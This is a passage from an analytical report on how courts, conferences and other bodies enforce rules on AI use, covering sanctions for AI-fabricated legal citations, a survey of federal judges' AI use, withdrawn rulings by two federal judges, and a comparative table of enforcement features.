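The same pattern holds in the larger set of 19 American matters described in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), in which courts fined, removed, suspended, referred or publicly reprimanded lawyers over false authorities. The orders rest on existing rules. The federal trial court in Gauthier has a local rule on verifying generative AI's output, but Vaquill records the $2,000 penalty under Rule 11. The Fifth Circuit, which had dropped its proposal for an AI certificate, fined a lawyer $2,500 in 2026 under an ordinary appellate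 rule and its inherent authority.

Penalties for fabricated citations therefore rest overwhelmingly on general duties. The comparison with AI-specific rules is not quite fair, since most of those rules date from 2026 and have had little time to produce cases. But a judge can apply general duties, like Florida's filing rule, without asking whether anyone used AI. A judge applying a disclosure rule would have to settle that first. Charlotin's file lists no named tool for about 80% of the US lawyer decisions, and in most of them the AI use is only "Implied".

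Both lists contain only cases of false material, so they cannot show whether courts also punish AI misuse that leaves nothing false in a filing. The closest thing to an AI-specific penalty is a June 2026 order by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which suspended two immigration lawyers from practice before it for six months and required their firm to certify any AI use in its filings for two years. The court imposed this disclosure rule in response to dishonesty, on people it already had reason to watch.

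Signing rules also reach lawyers who did not use AI. In a Wyoming case against Walmart, a lawyer drafted motions on his firm's own AI platform, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The court fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the motions without reading them. In June 2026, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified two local lawyers and fined them $1,000 each over filings that out-of-state colleagues had written. Penalizing signers is easier to defend than ICML's rejection of papers over a co-author's conduct as a reviewer, because the signers could have read the filings.

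### How reliable the detectors are

Charlotin's database does not record who noticed each error, so the share found by opposing lawyers is unknown. But opposing lawyers have to answer the brief anyway, and in Mata v. Avianca the airline's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find.

This check can fail, as in the Mississippi case, where lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees cited hallucinated cases. In Georgia, false citations got past a trial judge in a murder case. An opponent's complaint does not guarantee a prompt response. In the Oregon case, opposing lawyers raised the problem in April 2025, but the lawyer did not address it until the judges questioned him that November. In a federal court in Tennessee, a trucking company pointed out its opponent's nonexistent cases, and the court noted the allegation but imposed no sanction.

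Publishing the penalties has caused a small problem by spreading a fake decision. The judge in Mata attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his opinion as a warning. Lexis and Westlaw both loaded its full text and linked its citations, which pointed to more fake cases, but removed the text within days. UNC Law Library reports that only one other court has cited the invented decision since, in an order disciplining a lawyer.

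### How courts set the penalty

Oregon has something close to a price list. An earlier state decision set $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. In Doiban, the brief had at least 15 fake cases and nine fake quotations, so the formula gave

15 × $500 + 9 × $1,000 = $16,500

The judges reduced this to $10,000 because the lawyer had explained himself, adopted new procedures, and responded before the earlier decision came out. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a federal court in Oregon applied the same rates and reached $15,500. It then added the other side's legal fees, for a total of $110,204, the largest American penalty involving a lawyer in Charlotin's database.

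Elsewhere judges have no formula and often link the penalty to how the lawyer behaved after someone raised the problem. The Fifth Circuit wrote that its $2,500 fine would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. One lawyer in the Ninth Circuit case told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then said it was possible that someone had. The court based the severity of its discipline on that lack of candour.

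Lawyers who are honest about using AI may still be sanctioned. A court-appointed defence lawyer in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit promptly admitted using a legal research tool. His briefs contained three invented quotations and misdescribed two real decisions, though they cited no fake cases. He lost his fee for the appeal, and the court reported him to Kentucky's disciplinary authorities.

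Rewarding candour gives courts information that few professional bodies can get. A judge who finds a false citation can ask about AI use, and a false answer is a second, more serious offence. Courts in six of Vaquill's 19 matters also sent their orders to state bars or disciplinary offices, so licensing authorities learn of these breaches without looking for them. It is much harder to track what the authorities then do. Of those six referrals, only Nebraska's had led to a reported licence suspension.

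### Which lawyers get caught

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked up the lawyers and firms behind the 114 decisions in her sample. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices, 40% had two to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 64 cases and the defence in 35. The remaining 15 cases were of other kinds.

The usual explanation, which Pfefferkorn shares, is that small practices have heavy caseloads and nobody to check a draft. This is probably part of the reason. But she also says small and solo practices dominate the American profession, so a share of 90% may not be far above what chance would produce. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, or settle them quietly with the other side. A fair comparison would need the number of court filings by firms of each size, which Pfefferkorn did not have.

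Lawyers can't avoid the problem by buying a professional tool. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34, but products from Westlaw and Lexis appeared too. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from such legal research systems, though newer systems may do better.

### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves account for about 60% of the American decisions, and courts treat them more gently than lawyers. One run of entries in Charlotin's database includes 34 US decisions dated from 4 to 14 November 2025, of which 21 concerned self-represented people and 13 lawyers.

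| Outcome recorded | Self-represented (21) | Lawyers (13) |
|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 8 | 3 |
| Warning or admonishment | 10 | 3 |
| Order to explain | 1 | 3 |
| Fine, costs, censure or other concrete measure | 1 | 4 |
| Case dismissed | 1 | 0 |

The only fine for a self-represented person was $100, while a Colorado lawyer owed $28,000 in fines and costs. In the dismissed case, the plaintiff had apologised for relying on an AI drafting tool, and the court declined to pursue sanctions for the false citations. Two weeks of decisions are too few to estimate precise rates, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

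Courts have good reasons for this leniency. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is poorly placed to know that a plausible-looking case may not exist, and has no licence to suspend. But the other side still has to look up the fake cases, often at its own expense, which a warning doesn't cover. Courts can be harsher. In June 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's costs.

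### Whether rising counts mean failure

Courts have clearly shown two parts of governance capacity: rules that cover fabricated citations, and the ability to establish and punish breaches. It is much less certain whether they have changed lawyers' behaviour, because the number of cases has kept rising.

The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, and at the 2026 pace about 465 decisions a year will involve one of them, or roughly one for every 2,800 lawyers. This ratio understates how common fabricated citations are among lawyers who file in court, because many lawyers never sign a court filing and many fabricated citations never lead to a written decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of lawyers file regularly and that judges issue a written decision on about one fabricated filing in six. There would then be about one fabricated filing a year for every 120 lawyers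 who file regularly. The number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI would be a better denominator, but nobody knows it. Decisions also don't match lawyers one to one, since some involve several lawyers and some lawyers appear in several decisions.

Better detection explains part of the rise. Pfefferkorn found 114 decisions up to 7 October 2025, but a year later Charlotin's file had about 225 for the period up to the end of 2025. New decisions alone would explain the difference only if the last 12 weeks of 2025 produced about as many as the previous 28 months, so Charlotin had probably also found older ones. Judges may also be writing about errors they once treated as slips. In 11 of the 34 decisions from November 2025, Charlotin recorded a single false item.

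Greater use of AI must also explain part of the rise in fabricated citations, since almost no lawyers had access to chatbots before late 2022. If twice as many lawyers draft with AI and are as careless as before, the number of fabricated citations will double. The number can therefore rise even as lawyers become more careful.

Some judges think the penalties are too weak. A federal judge in Alabama wrote in July 2025 that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The Sixth Circuit wrote in March 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate" and fined two lawyers $15,000 each.

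Repeat offenders seem to support these judges' view, but there are few of them. Five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample. One was in four cases within 30 days, so he may have filed most of the false briefs before anyone penalised him. In a clearer example, a federal court in Colorado fined a lawyer and his firm $3,000 in 2025 and, in the same case, a further $5,000 in 2026 after another miscited case. Most penalised lawyers don't reappear, though many have had little time to do so. The larger failure would be that lawyers who have never faced a penalty have not learned from those who did.

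Comparing lawyers with self-represented people gives a rough test of whether the penalties work. Only lawyers risk their licence, and courts rarely fine self-represented people. If the penalties worked well, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of the cases. Their share of the two groups' US total barely changed, from 42% in October 2025 to 40% a year later. The test assumes that AI use grew at about the same rate in both groups. If it grew faster among lawyers, the penalties may have had an effect that the shares don't show.

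The total also grew more steadily in 2026 than the yearly figures suggest. In late December 2025 it was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database then gained about 5.3 cases a day until 17 May, and about 5.0 a day from May to 10 October. Most of the acceleration therefore came in 2025. If lawyers and litigants used AI more during 2026, a steady rate of new cases would mean that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings went wrong. But one researcher maintains the list with the help of contributors, and the pace may partly reflect how fast they can add cases. New decisions also take time to reach him, so the figures for recent months will probably rise.

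## Surveys and error reports from inside judges' chambers

Judges who penalise lawyers for citing invented cases also use AI, as do their law clerks and interns. The research and drafts produced in a judge's chambers (the judge's office and staff) stay private, and only the ruling becomes public. Evidence of this AI use comes mainly from one careful survey and a few public rulings that contained errors.

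### What federal judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of US federal judges by Northwestern University researchers working with a federal judge. They listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and randomly selected 29% of each group, 502 in all. They emailed these judges a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 replied.

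Of the 112 judges, 69 (61.6%) had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most popular tool was Westlaw's AI search, and the most common purpose was legal research. Two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions.

The figure of 61.6% may be too high. A later question asked what the judges used AI for, and 51% answered that they did not use it in their work. That group included 15 judges who had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. If the later answer was correct for all 15, the share of users falls to 54 out of 112, or 48%.

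The judges' rules for their staff vary widely. A third of the 108 who answered permit AI use, and a few of those encourage it. Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. The rest have no staff. These labels don't always match the actual rules. One judge who "prohibits" AI lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw, while another with "no official policy" bars staff from using it to draft court documents. One judge who permits AI warns clerks that citing an invented case is a "terminable offense".

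Judges also reported on AI use by others in their chambers. About 45% said nobody else there used AI, and a few said they did not know. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss their staff's AI use than to report use that did not happen.

### The 390 judges who did not reply

With 112 replies, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.616 × 0.384 / 112) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points either way, which gives a range of about 53% to 71%. This margin covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that the judges who replied resemble the 390 who did not, and the survey cannot show that they do.

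The share of all 502 judges who used AI could range from about 14% (69/502), if none of the 390 who did not reply used it, to about 91% (459/502), if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but AI users would still be a minority of the 502 if fewer than 182 of the judges who did not reply (47%) used AI, compared with 62% of those who replied.

The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, while judges with something to hide may have stayed silent, especially since two colleagues had recently had to explain AI errors to the Senate. Bankruptcy judges replied much more often than appeals judges, only six of whom answered. Weighting the four groups by their actual size changes the estimate only slightly, to about 63%, so differences in response rates between groups are less of a concern than which judges replied within each group.

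A larger survey, of nearly 1,000 judges, may help, though it may have dealt mostly with evidence at trial and not with what judges do in chambers. The federal judiciary's advisers were still reviewing the results in May 2026, when they delayed their work on AI evidence (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*).

### Two withdrawn rulings

In July 2025 two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented material. That October both answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Their letters are unusually direct evidence of how AI errors end up in issued rulings.

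In an opinion dated 30 June, Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about the opinion's errors, which Grassley (2025) lists in his letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. It also attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and described other courts as having refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July and issued a new one on 19 August, with the same result.

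Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. Chambers policy banned generative AI for researching or drafting opinions, but Neals had told his staff this only verbally. The intern's law school also banned its use during internships. Drafts normally went through several rounds of review, including a citation check, but an early draft reached the public docket without them.

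This account is incomplete because Neals did not explain who put the draft on the docket. Legal research would also explain false quotations from court decisions more easily than it would explain invented statements by the defendants.

Two bans on AI use covered the intern, but the breach came to light only when the defendants' lawyers pointed out false statements in the opinion three weeks later. If ChatGPT's answers had been accurate, Neals would probably never have learned that anyone had used it. If he had received the Northwestern questionnaire that June, he could honestly have replied that his staff did not use AI. He has since put the ban in writing and tightened his review of drafts. A written ban makes it harder for an intern to plead ignorance, but Neals still has no obvious way to notice careful use. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in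 Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors thought a ban was the wrong lesson and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

Wingate's order of 20 July temporarily blocked parts of a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* reports that the order named the wrong parties, described allegations that were not in the lawsuit and quoted phrases that do not appear in the law. The state's lawyers asked him to correct it, and he replaced it on 23 July. They also asked for an explanation, which he said was not warranted.

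Judge Wingate explained the errors in his order in October, after Grassley had written to him. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information from the case file as the basis for a draft, and Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight". He mentions no chambers rule on AI, either before the error or since. A second law clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. These checks are more practical than a ban because they don't depend on knowing whether anyone used AI. However, the printouts would not have exposed most of the errors in his order, which concerned the parties, the allegations and the text of the law.

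The key passages of the two letters are nearly identical, which weakens the letters as independent accounts. Each judge wrote that his standard practice was "several levels of review" and that the draft "should have never been docketed". The same adviser may have helped both judges.

They also disagree with Grassley about how open the corrections were. He complained that the new CorMedix opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote that does, but the sentence he quoted refers only to a preliminary draft that the court had issued inadvertently. Readers would not learn from it that the draft contained false quotations or that AI was involved.

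Both judges wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the staff member responsible, but did not say what it was. Neither judge seems to have been penalized.

### When a lawyer's invented cases reach a ruling

A judge can also issue false citations when nobody in chambers has used a chatbot. In a San Diego dispute over a dog, a family court commissioner, who decides cases much as a judge does, signed an order on pet visits that relied partly on two nonexistent cases cited by a lawyer. The state appeal court fined the lawyer $5,000 and warned judges to verify authorities before they sign, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). The commissioner had by then become a Superior Court judge.

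In the Georgia murder case, too, the state supreme court found "numerous fictitious or misattributed case citations" in the trial court's own order, according to Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026). The prosecutor received a six-month bar. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that another Georgia court had already overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases.

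Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told the magazine that lawyers who make such mistakes get sanctioned, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law." This is a slight exaggeration, since a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, though it does bind the parties at once, as it did in the Georgia murder case.

### The interim guidance and what followed

The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eight days after both judges had withdrawn their rulings. A task force of judges and court staff wrote it. The judiciary had set up the group earlier that year, so the work probably began before the errors came to light. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance to Grassley as "general, non-technical suggestions" for all federal judges and their staff.

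The guidance warns against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI, and urges extreme caution when using AI to help with novel legal questions. Users should check all AI output independently and consider whether to disclose AI use and to whom. Both users and the people who approve AI use remain accountable for the work. The guidance also encourages courts to define which tasks AI tools may be used for.

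Following the advice to check everything would have prevented both incidents. But the guidance is only a recommendation, and the Administrative Office mentioned no way to find breaches and no penalty for them, so it amounts to a declaration. The same letter is much firmer about lawyers, listing the measures judges can take against them, including referral to state disciplinary authorities, contempt and sanctions under Rule 11. The office does not systematically track how often judges exercise these powers in response to AI use.

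When Grassley published the letters, he called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent AI policies" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*). More than a year later, there is no sign of a permanent national policy on AI in federal chambers. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the Northwestern survey, told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). He called the courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI tools and training judges to use them. In the survey, 61% of judges said that their court had offered no AI training or that they were unsure whether it had.

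AI misuse was among the main topics at a 2026 meeting of the federal judiciary's leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. Their stalled national project, however, concerns evidence at trial and would not have applied to either withdrawn ruling. New York's state courts already limit judges and staff to approved tools. In the federal courts, much of the initiative has come from individual judges. Rodriguez and two colleagues founded a group early in 2026 that offers AI training to other judges, and about 350 had joined by June.

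### Why courts rarely punish judges

The courts' enforcement against lawyers differs from their enforcement against judges at almost every step.

| | Lawyer who files a false citation | Federal judge who issues one |
|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice | The opposing lawyer or the judge | The losing party or an appeal court |
| Main duty | Rule 11 and state conduct rules | The judges' code of conduct, which requires competent and diligent work |
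| Who can demand an explanation | The judge | Not the parties |
| Who decides on a penalty | A judge or a state licensing authority | Other federal judges |
| Common result | A warning or a fine, sometimes suspension | Correction or reversal of the ruling |

Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Law360 that demands for an explanation are "a one-way street" from judges to lawyers. She called the judges' code "largely aspirational" because it lacks a strict enforcement mechanism. Bruce Green of Fordham Law School replied in effect that the code already covers the problem, since a judge who cites nonexistent decisions has not worked competently or diligently. But he considered a sanction for a single incident "highly unlikely". They agree on the likely outcome and disagree mostly about whether the code is a real rule.

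Anyone can file a complaint against a federal judge under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act, and the chief judge of the circuit (a regional group of courts) reviews it first. The Judicial Council of the Third Circuit's *In re* (2025) describes the statute as covering conduct that harms the effective running of the courts. Chief judges can dismiss complaints that merely attack a ruling. If a complaint succeeds, other judges can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but only Congress can remove a judge with life tenure, by impeachment.

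These limits protect judicial independence. If a bad ruling could lead to punishment, governments and losing litigants would use complaints to pressure judges. This is a strong reason not to discipline judges for their view of the law, but a weaker reason to spare a judge who issues a draft without checking it, because whether a quotation exists doesn't depend on anyone's view of the law. Neals reached the same result in both CorMedix opinions, so a reviewing body could have examined how the first one came to be issued without asking whether he had decided the case correctly.

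Each judge's chambers is also a separate workplace. A chief judge does not supervise how a colleague's clerks do their research and has no right to read their drafts, and a complainant knows even less about their work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Upshot Of The Wynn and Boasberg Complaints* (2026), a critical commentary on two misconduct complaints unrelated to AI, argues that the federal judiciary makes no inquiries of its own and leaves the whole burden of proof to the complainant. If that is right, someone who suspected a judge of relying on a chatbot would have to prove something only the judge and the staff could know.

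The losing side can act as a check on judges, and it found the errors in both federal cases. But its interest usually ends once the judge corrects the ruling, and lawyers are reluctant to accuse a judge who may decide their next case. The winning side has no reason to complain. An invented case in a ruling that nobody appeals could easily go unnoticed.

In the two federal cases, pressure from outside the courts produced the explanations. Wingate had refused to explain himself to the parties but answered a senator. The senator's role is close to that of the "informed outsiders" that King and Lenox thought self-regulation needs, but a Senate committee can follow up only the few incidents that reach the news.

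Green thought public embarrassment was enough for these two judges, and he may be right, since both changed how their chambers work. There is no evidence about whether other judges did the same. About six weeks after the letters became public, a quarter of the judges who answered the survey still had no official policy.

### A fine in Spain and a bill in New York

No American body seems to have publicly disciplined a judge over AI, but Spain's General Council of the Judiciary has. In 2026 it fined a provincial judge €1,000 over a ruling written with ChatGPT's help, according to the OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026). He had left some of his exchanges with the chatbot in the text, according to Zol FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia*, which cites Spanish media. The official handling the case proposed suspending him for 15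 days for using AI as a partial substitute for his judicial work. The council's disciplinary commission rejected the suspension because it thought he had used AI only as support.

The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026) reports that the fine was for disclosing case information through an unauthorised outside channel, not for using AI as such. The breach came to light only because the judge was careless with his text. The case shows that a judicial council can punish a judge under an ordinary duty of confidentiality, but it gives little reason to think that Spain would have caught a more careful judge. Since January 2026, the council has restricted judges to AI systems that it or the responsible administration supplies, which should make future breaches easier to prove.

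In November 2026 New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill, S.10741, that would prohibit judges from using "fabricated legal authority" in their rulings, according to Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Judges could still use AI, but issuing a ruling that cites nonexistent cases or statutes would count as misconduct, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, then decide on a penalty.

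The bill would settle whether citing an invented precedent is misconduct or only a legal error, a question that remains open in California. Its main weakness is its narrow scope. Hinchey cited errors by judges across the country, and the Queens Daily Eagle names Neals, Wingate and an Oklahoma judge who admitted issuing AI-generated fictitious citations. A similar rule would clearly cover the Oklahoma judge's error. But Neals's opinion mostly misquoted and misdescribed real decisions, and Wingate's order invented allegations and parties. A New York judge who made the same mistakes might escape the new penalty unless the commission read "fabricated legal authority" broadly.

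## Which features go with rules that are enforced

The table scores eleven rules on the seven features suggested by research on self-regulation, so that the features can be compared with the record of penalties. Each row concerns a single type of breach, because one rule can cover many kinds of conduct. "Partly" means either that the feature is present to some extent or that there is little public evidence about it. The scores are judgements, and another reader would probably change several of them.

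| Rule and breach | Binding duty | Precise act | Visible trace | Motive to look | Control | Independent decision | Money and staff | Known penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado conduct rules: citing an invented case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least one suspension |
| Federal Rule 11: citing an invented case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Many fines |
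| arXiv: posting invented references | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Probably some bans, no count |
| ICML Policy A: using an LLM at all | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 497 papers rejected |
| ICML Policy B: letting an LLM judge the paper | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | None |
| Journal disclosure rules: not declaring AI use | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No public count |
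| California rule 10.430: court staff exposing confidential data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | None found |
| California Standard 10.80: judges exposing confidential data | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | None found |
| New Mexico Medical Board policy: not telling a patient about AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | None found |
| Vatican decree: not labelling AI content | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | None found |
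| Diocese of Biloxi policy: using AI without permission | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | None found |

### How two rows got their scores

The Colorado row concerns a lawyer who cites an invented case. The duty is binding because the rules on competence and honesty to a court apply to everyone with a Colorado licence. The 2026 amendments do not change this score because the Colorado Judicial Branch left the competence rule itself unchanged. The act is precise, even though "competence" is a vague word, because whether a case exists is a matter of fact. The brief stays in the court's file, where anyone can check it, and the opposing lawyer gains from doing so. The state controls the licence the lawyer needs to earn a living. A disciplinary judge appointed by the state supreme court decides disciplinary cases, and lawyers' annual fees pay for the office that brings them. That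 office had a lawyer suspended for citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

The same rules would score much worse if a lawyer pasted a client's letter into a public chatbot. The duty, the licence and the disciplinary judge would be the same, but "visible trace" and "motive to look" would both change to "no".

The row for California court staff concerns a clerk who types confidential information into a public AI system. *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) requires every court that allows generative AI to ban this in a local policy, which the court can enforce as the clerk's employer. The rule defines the banned act unusually precisely. It lists what counts as personal information, from driver's licence numbers to witnesses' phone numbers, and defines a public system as one that lets outsiders see what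 the court enters or use it to train AI. The Santa Barbara Superior Court warns in its policy (2025) that generative AI is also an optional feature of ordinary programs such as Adobe Acrobat, so a clerk could break the rule without opening a chatbot.

The court can log what happens on its own computers but not on a clerk's phone, which makes the trace "partly" visible. Its technology staff could look for breaches, but the witness whose phone number leaked will probably never know. The court controls the clerk's job and decides whether the clerk broke the policy, although public employees can usually contest a dismissal before somebody else. There is little public evidence on how much staff time courts spend checking for breaches. The rule specifies no penalty, and none is known to have been imposed.

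Standard 10.80 has the same list of confidential information for judges, but it uses "should not" instead of a ban, so the judges' row has no binding duty. The row also scores lower on motive and control, because few people would inspect a judge's searches and judges are hard to remove.

### The case against each feature

All four rules with known or probable penalties are binding, and no body seems to have repeatedly penalised people for ignoring non-binding advice. But five of the other seven rules are binding too. Journals are the clearest case against using binding duties to explain enforcement. Thousands of them require authors to disclose AI use, but no publisher seems to have released a count of authors it penalised for failing to do so. A binding duty is probably necessary for regular enforcement but does little to bring it about.

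The Dutch tribunal's warning to a doctor for careless use of AI is a weak counterexample to the idea that an enforced rule must name a precise act. Doctors could easily disagree about what is careless, but this doctor had also made mistakes in medical advice, which are easier to establish. The California staff rule suggests that precision alone does not lead to enforcement, and precision can even make a duty easy to avoid. The rule requires staff to label AI content for the public only if the final version "consists entirely" of AI output, so a clerk who rewrote one sentence of a chatbot's press release would apparently not have to label it.

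ICML's Policy B listed forbidden uses of an LLM in some detail but still left gaps. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that, in a survey after the review process, 40.7% of reviewers under this policy said they had used an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness, a use the policy did not mention.

Whether breaking a rule leaves a visible trace distinguishes the rules with penalties from the rest better than any other feature in the table. Breaking three of the four rules with penalties leaves a clear trace, which is true of none of the other seven. The exception is ICML's ban, for which the organisers had to plant a trace. Invented references in research papers are a more serious counterexample, because journals and repositories catch only a fraction of them even though anyone can look them up.

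A body can also require records that show whether a rule was followed, though few do. Corporate Compliance Insights observes that many organisations promise human review of AI output, and asks who reviews it, by what standard, and what record they leave. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether a review was careful or skipped.

Courts give lawyers more reason to look for the other side's AI errors when they make the offender pay the legal fees. In a case that ended with a referral to the Alabama State Bar, a court awarded the opposing lawyers more than $55,000 for time spent on AI fabrications, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Törbel rewarded its fining official similarly. But finding errors doesn't always lead to a penalty. In the CorMedix lawsuit, the defendants' lawyers exposed the judge's errors, and he seems to have faced no penalty. In the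 Georgia murder appeal, the justices raised the errors themselves, though they had no stake in the outcome.

In every row, the body has at least partial control over something the violator needs. Medical boards are the best evidence that this is not enough, because they control the licence physicians need to work but have no known case of discipline over AI. ICML had no legal power but still penalised hundreds of people, which it could do because reviewers were waiting for decisions on their own papers.

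Control may also matter less for people who are inclined to obey. Among ICML reviewers who used no LLM and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy. They may have described their motives too favorably, and there was also a threat of rejection, but a rule can evidently influence many people before anyone is punished.

An independent decision-maker is the feature least clearly linked to enforcement. ICML's organisers wrote the ban, planted the phrases and decided who had broken the rule, and ICML has its programme chairs investigate all suspected misconduct. arXiv also judges its own cases. California's Commission on Judicial Performance is independent of the judges it oversees but has no known AI case. Independence may still matter for fairness, because an outside body might have objected to rejecting papers over one co-author's conduct as a reviewer, a practice the organisers had no particular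 reason to question.

The table can hardly show whether enforcement depends on money and staff, because ten of the eleven rows score "partly" on them. Federal judges are the main counterexample to the idea that it does. According to Bloomberg Government, they complained in 2025 that invented citations were distracting them from the merits of their cases, but they kept imposing penalties. Software did most of ICML's searching, but Agarwal and colleagues concede that area chairs might have to find new reviewers for papers that lost a review, so some of the work of enforcement could fall on volunteers who had broken no rule.

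A well-designed penalty may need hardly any staff to enforce. Compliance Today (2026), a magazine for compliance officers, reports that in Georgia, if an insurer fails to have a physician oversee its review of whether care is necessary, the care is approved automatically. The patient benefits directly from this penalty, so no inspector has to look for violations.

### Whether three features must occur together

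No single feature explains which rules are enforced, but three together might: a visible breach, someone who looks for it, and a penalty that matters to the offender. If all three are needed, enforcement should fail when any one is missing, and the record includes a case of each such failure.

- **No visible breach.** Under ICML's Policy B, the organisers had the same power to reject papers, but their hidden phrases could not separate forbidden from permitted use. ICML penalised nobody.
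- **Nobody who looks.** A journal can reject or retract a paper with invented references, which are plainly visible. Readers and editors seldom check them, so most go unpunished.
- **No penalty that matters.** In the two federal rulings withdrawn in July 2025, the errors were visible and the losing side found them. The judges corrected their rulings and kept their positions, with no public penalty.

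These comparisons support the combination, though each has another possible explanation. Policy B was also vaguer than Policy A. Journals receive far more references than their editors could check by hand. Judges escape discipline partly because the law protects their independence, which is a deliberate choice rather than a failure to enforce.

The Archdiocese of Los Angeles appears to be a counterexample to the claim that the three features are enough for rules to be enforced. Its technical staff can see what employees type into AI tools on its accounts, and it can dismiss employees. No penalties are known, but employers normally keep them private, so there may have been some.

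How much the table supports the combination depends on whether "partly" counts as having a feature. If only "yes" counts, two rules have all three features, the Colorado conduct rules and Rule 11, and both have led to penalties. But this leaves out arXiv's rule and ICML's ban, which also have known or probable penalties. If "partly" counts as well, seven rules have all three features, but three of them, the California staff rule, the Vatican decree and the Biloxi policy, have no known or probable penalties. The combination therefore looks sufficient but not necessary for penalties on the first count, and necessary but not sufficient on the second. There are too few cases to settle whether "partly" should count.

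### Other explanations

The visibility of errors may explain enforcement better than institutional design does. Courts have a long record of punishing lawyers for invented citations and almost none of punishing them for giving a client's secrets to a chatbot, although the same courts, rules and licences cover both. Institutional design can't explain that difference, but it does help explain why the same error has different consequences in different places. An invented reference can cost a lawyer thousands of dollars but usually goes unpunished in research. Each explanation probably accounts for part of the record, but the table doesn't show how much.

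Another possibility is that bodies punish people who submit work to them more readily than they punish their own staff and officers. All four rules with penalties apply to licensees, litigants, authors or reviewers, and all four internal rules in the table have no known penalties. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of American AI governance documents, found a partly similar split across seven types of harm. Offenders faced enforcement, while AI's creators, its developers and the agencies that deploy it faced only recommendations.

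Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users in the Georgia murder case, though only the prosecutor received a personal penalty. It also includes an April 2026 decision in which a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. Decisions of this kind correct the ruling without penalizing the person who wrote it.

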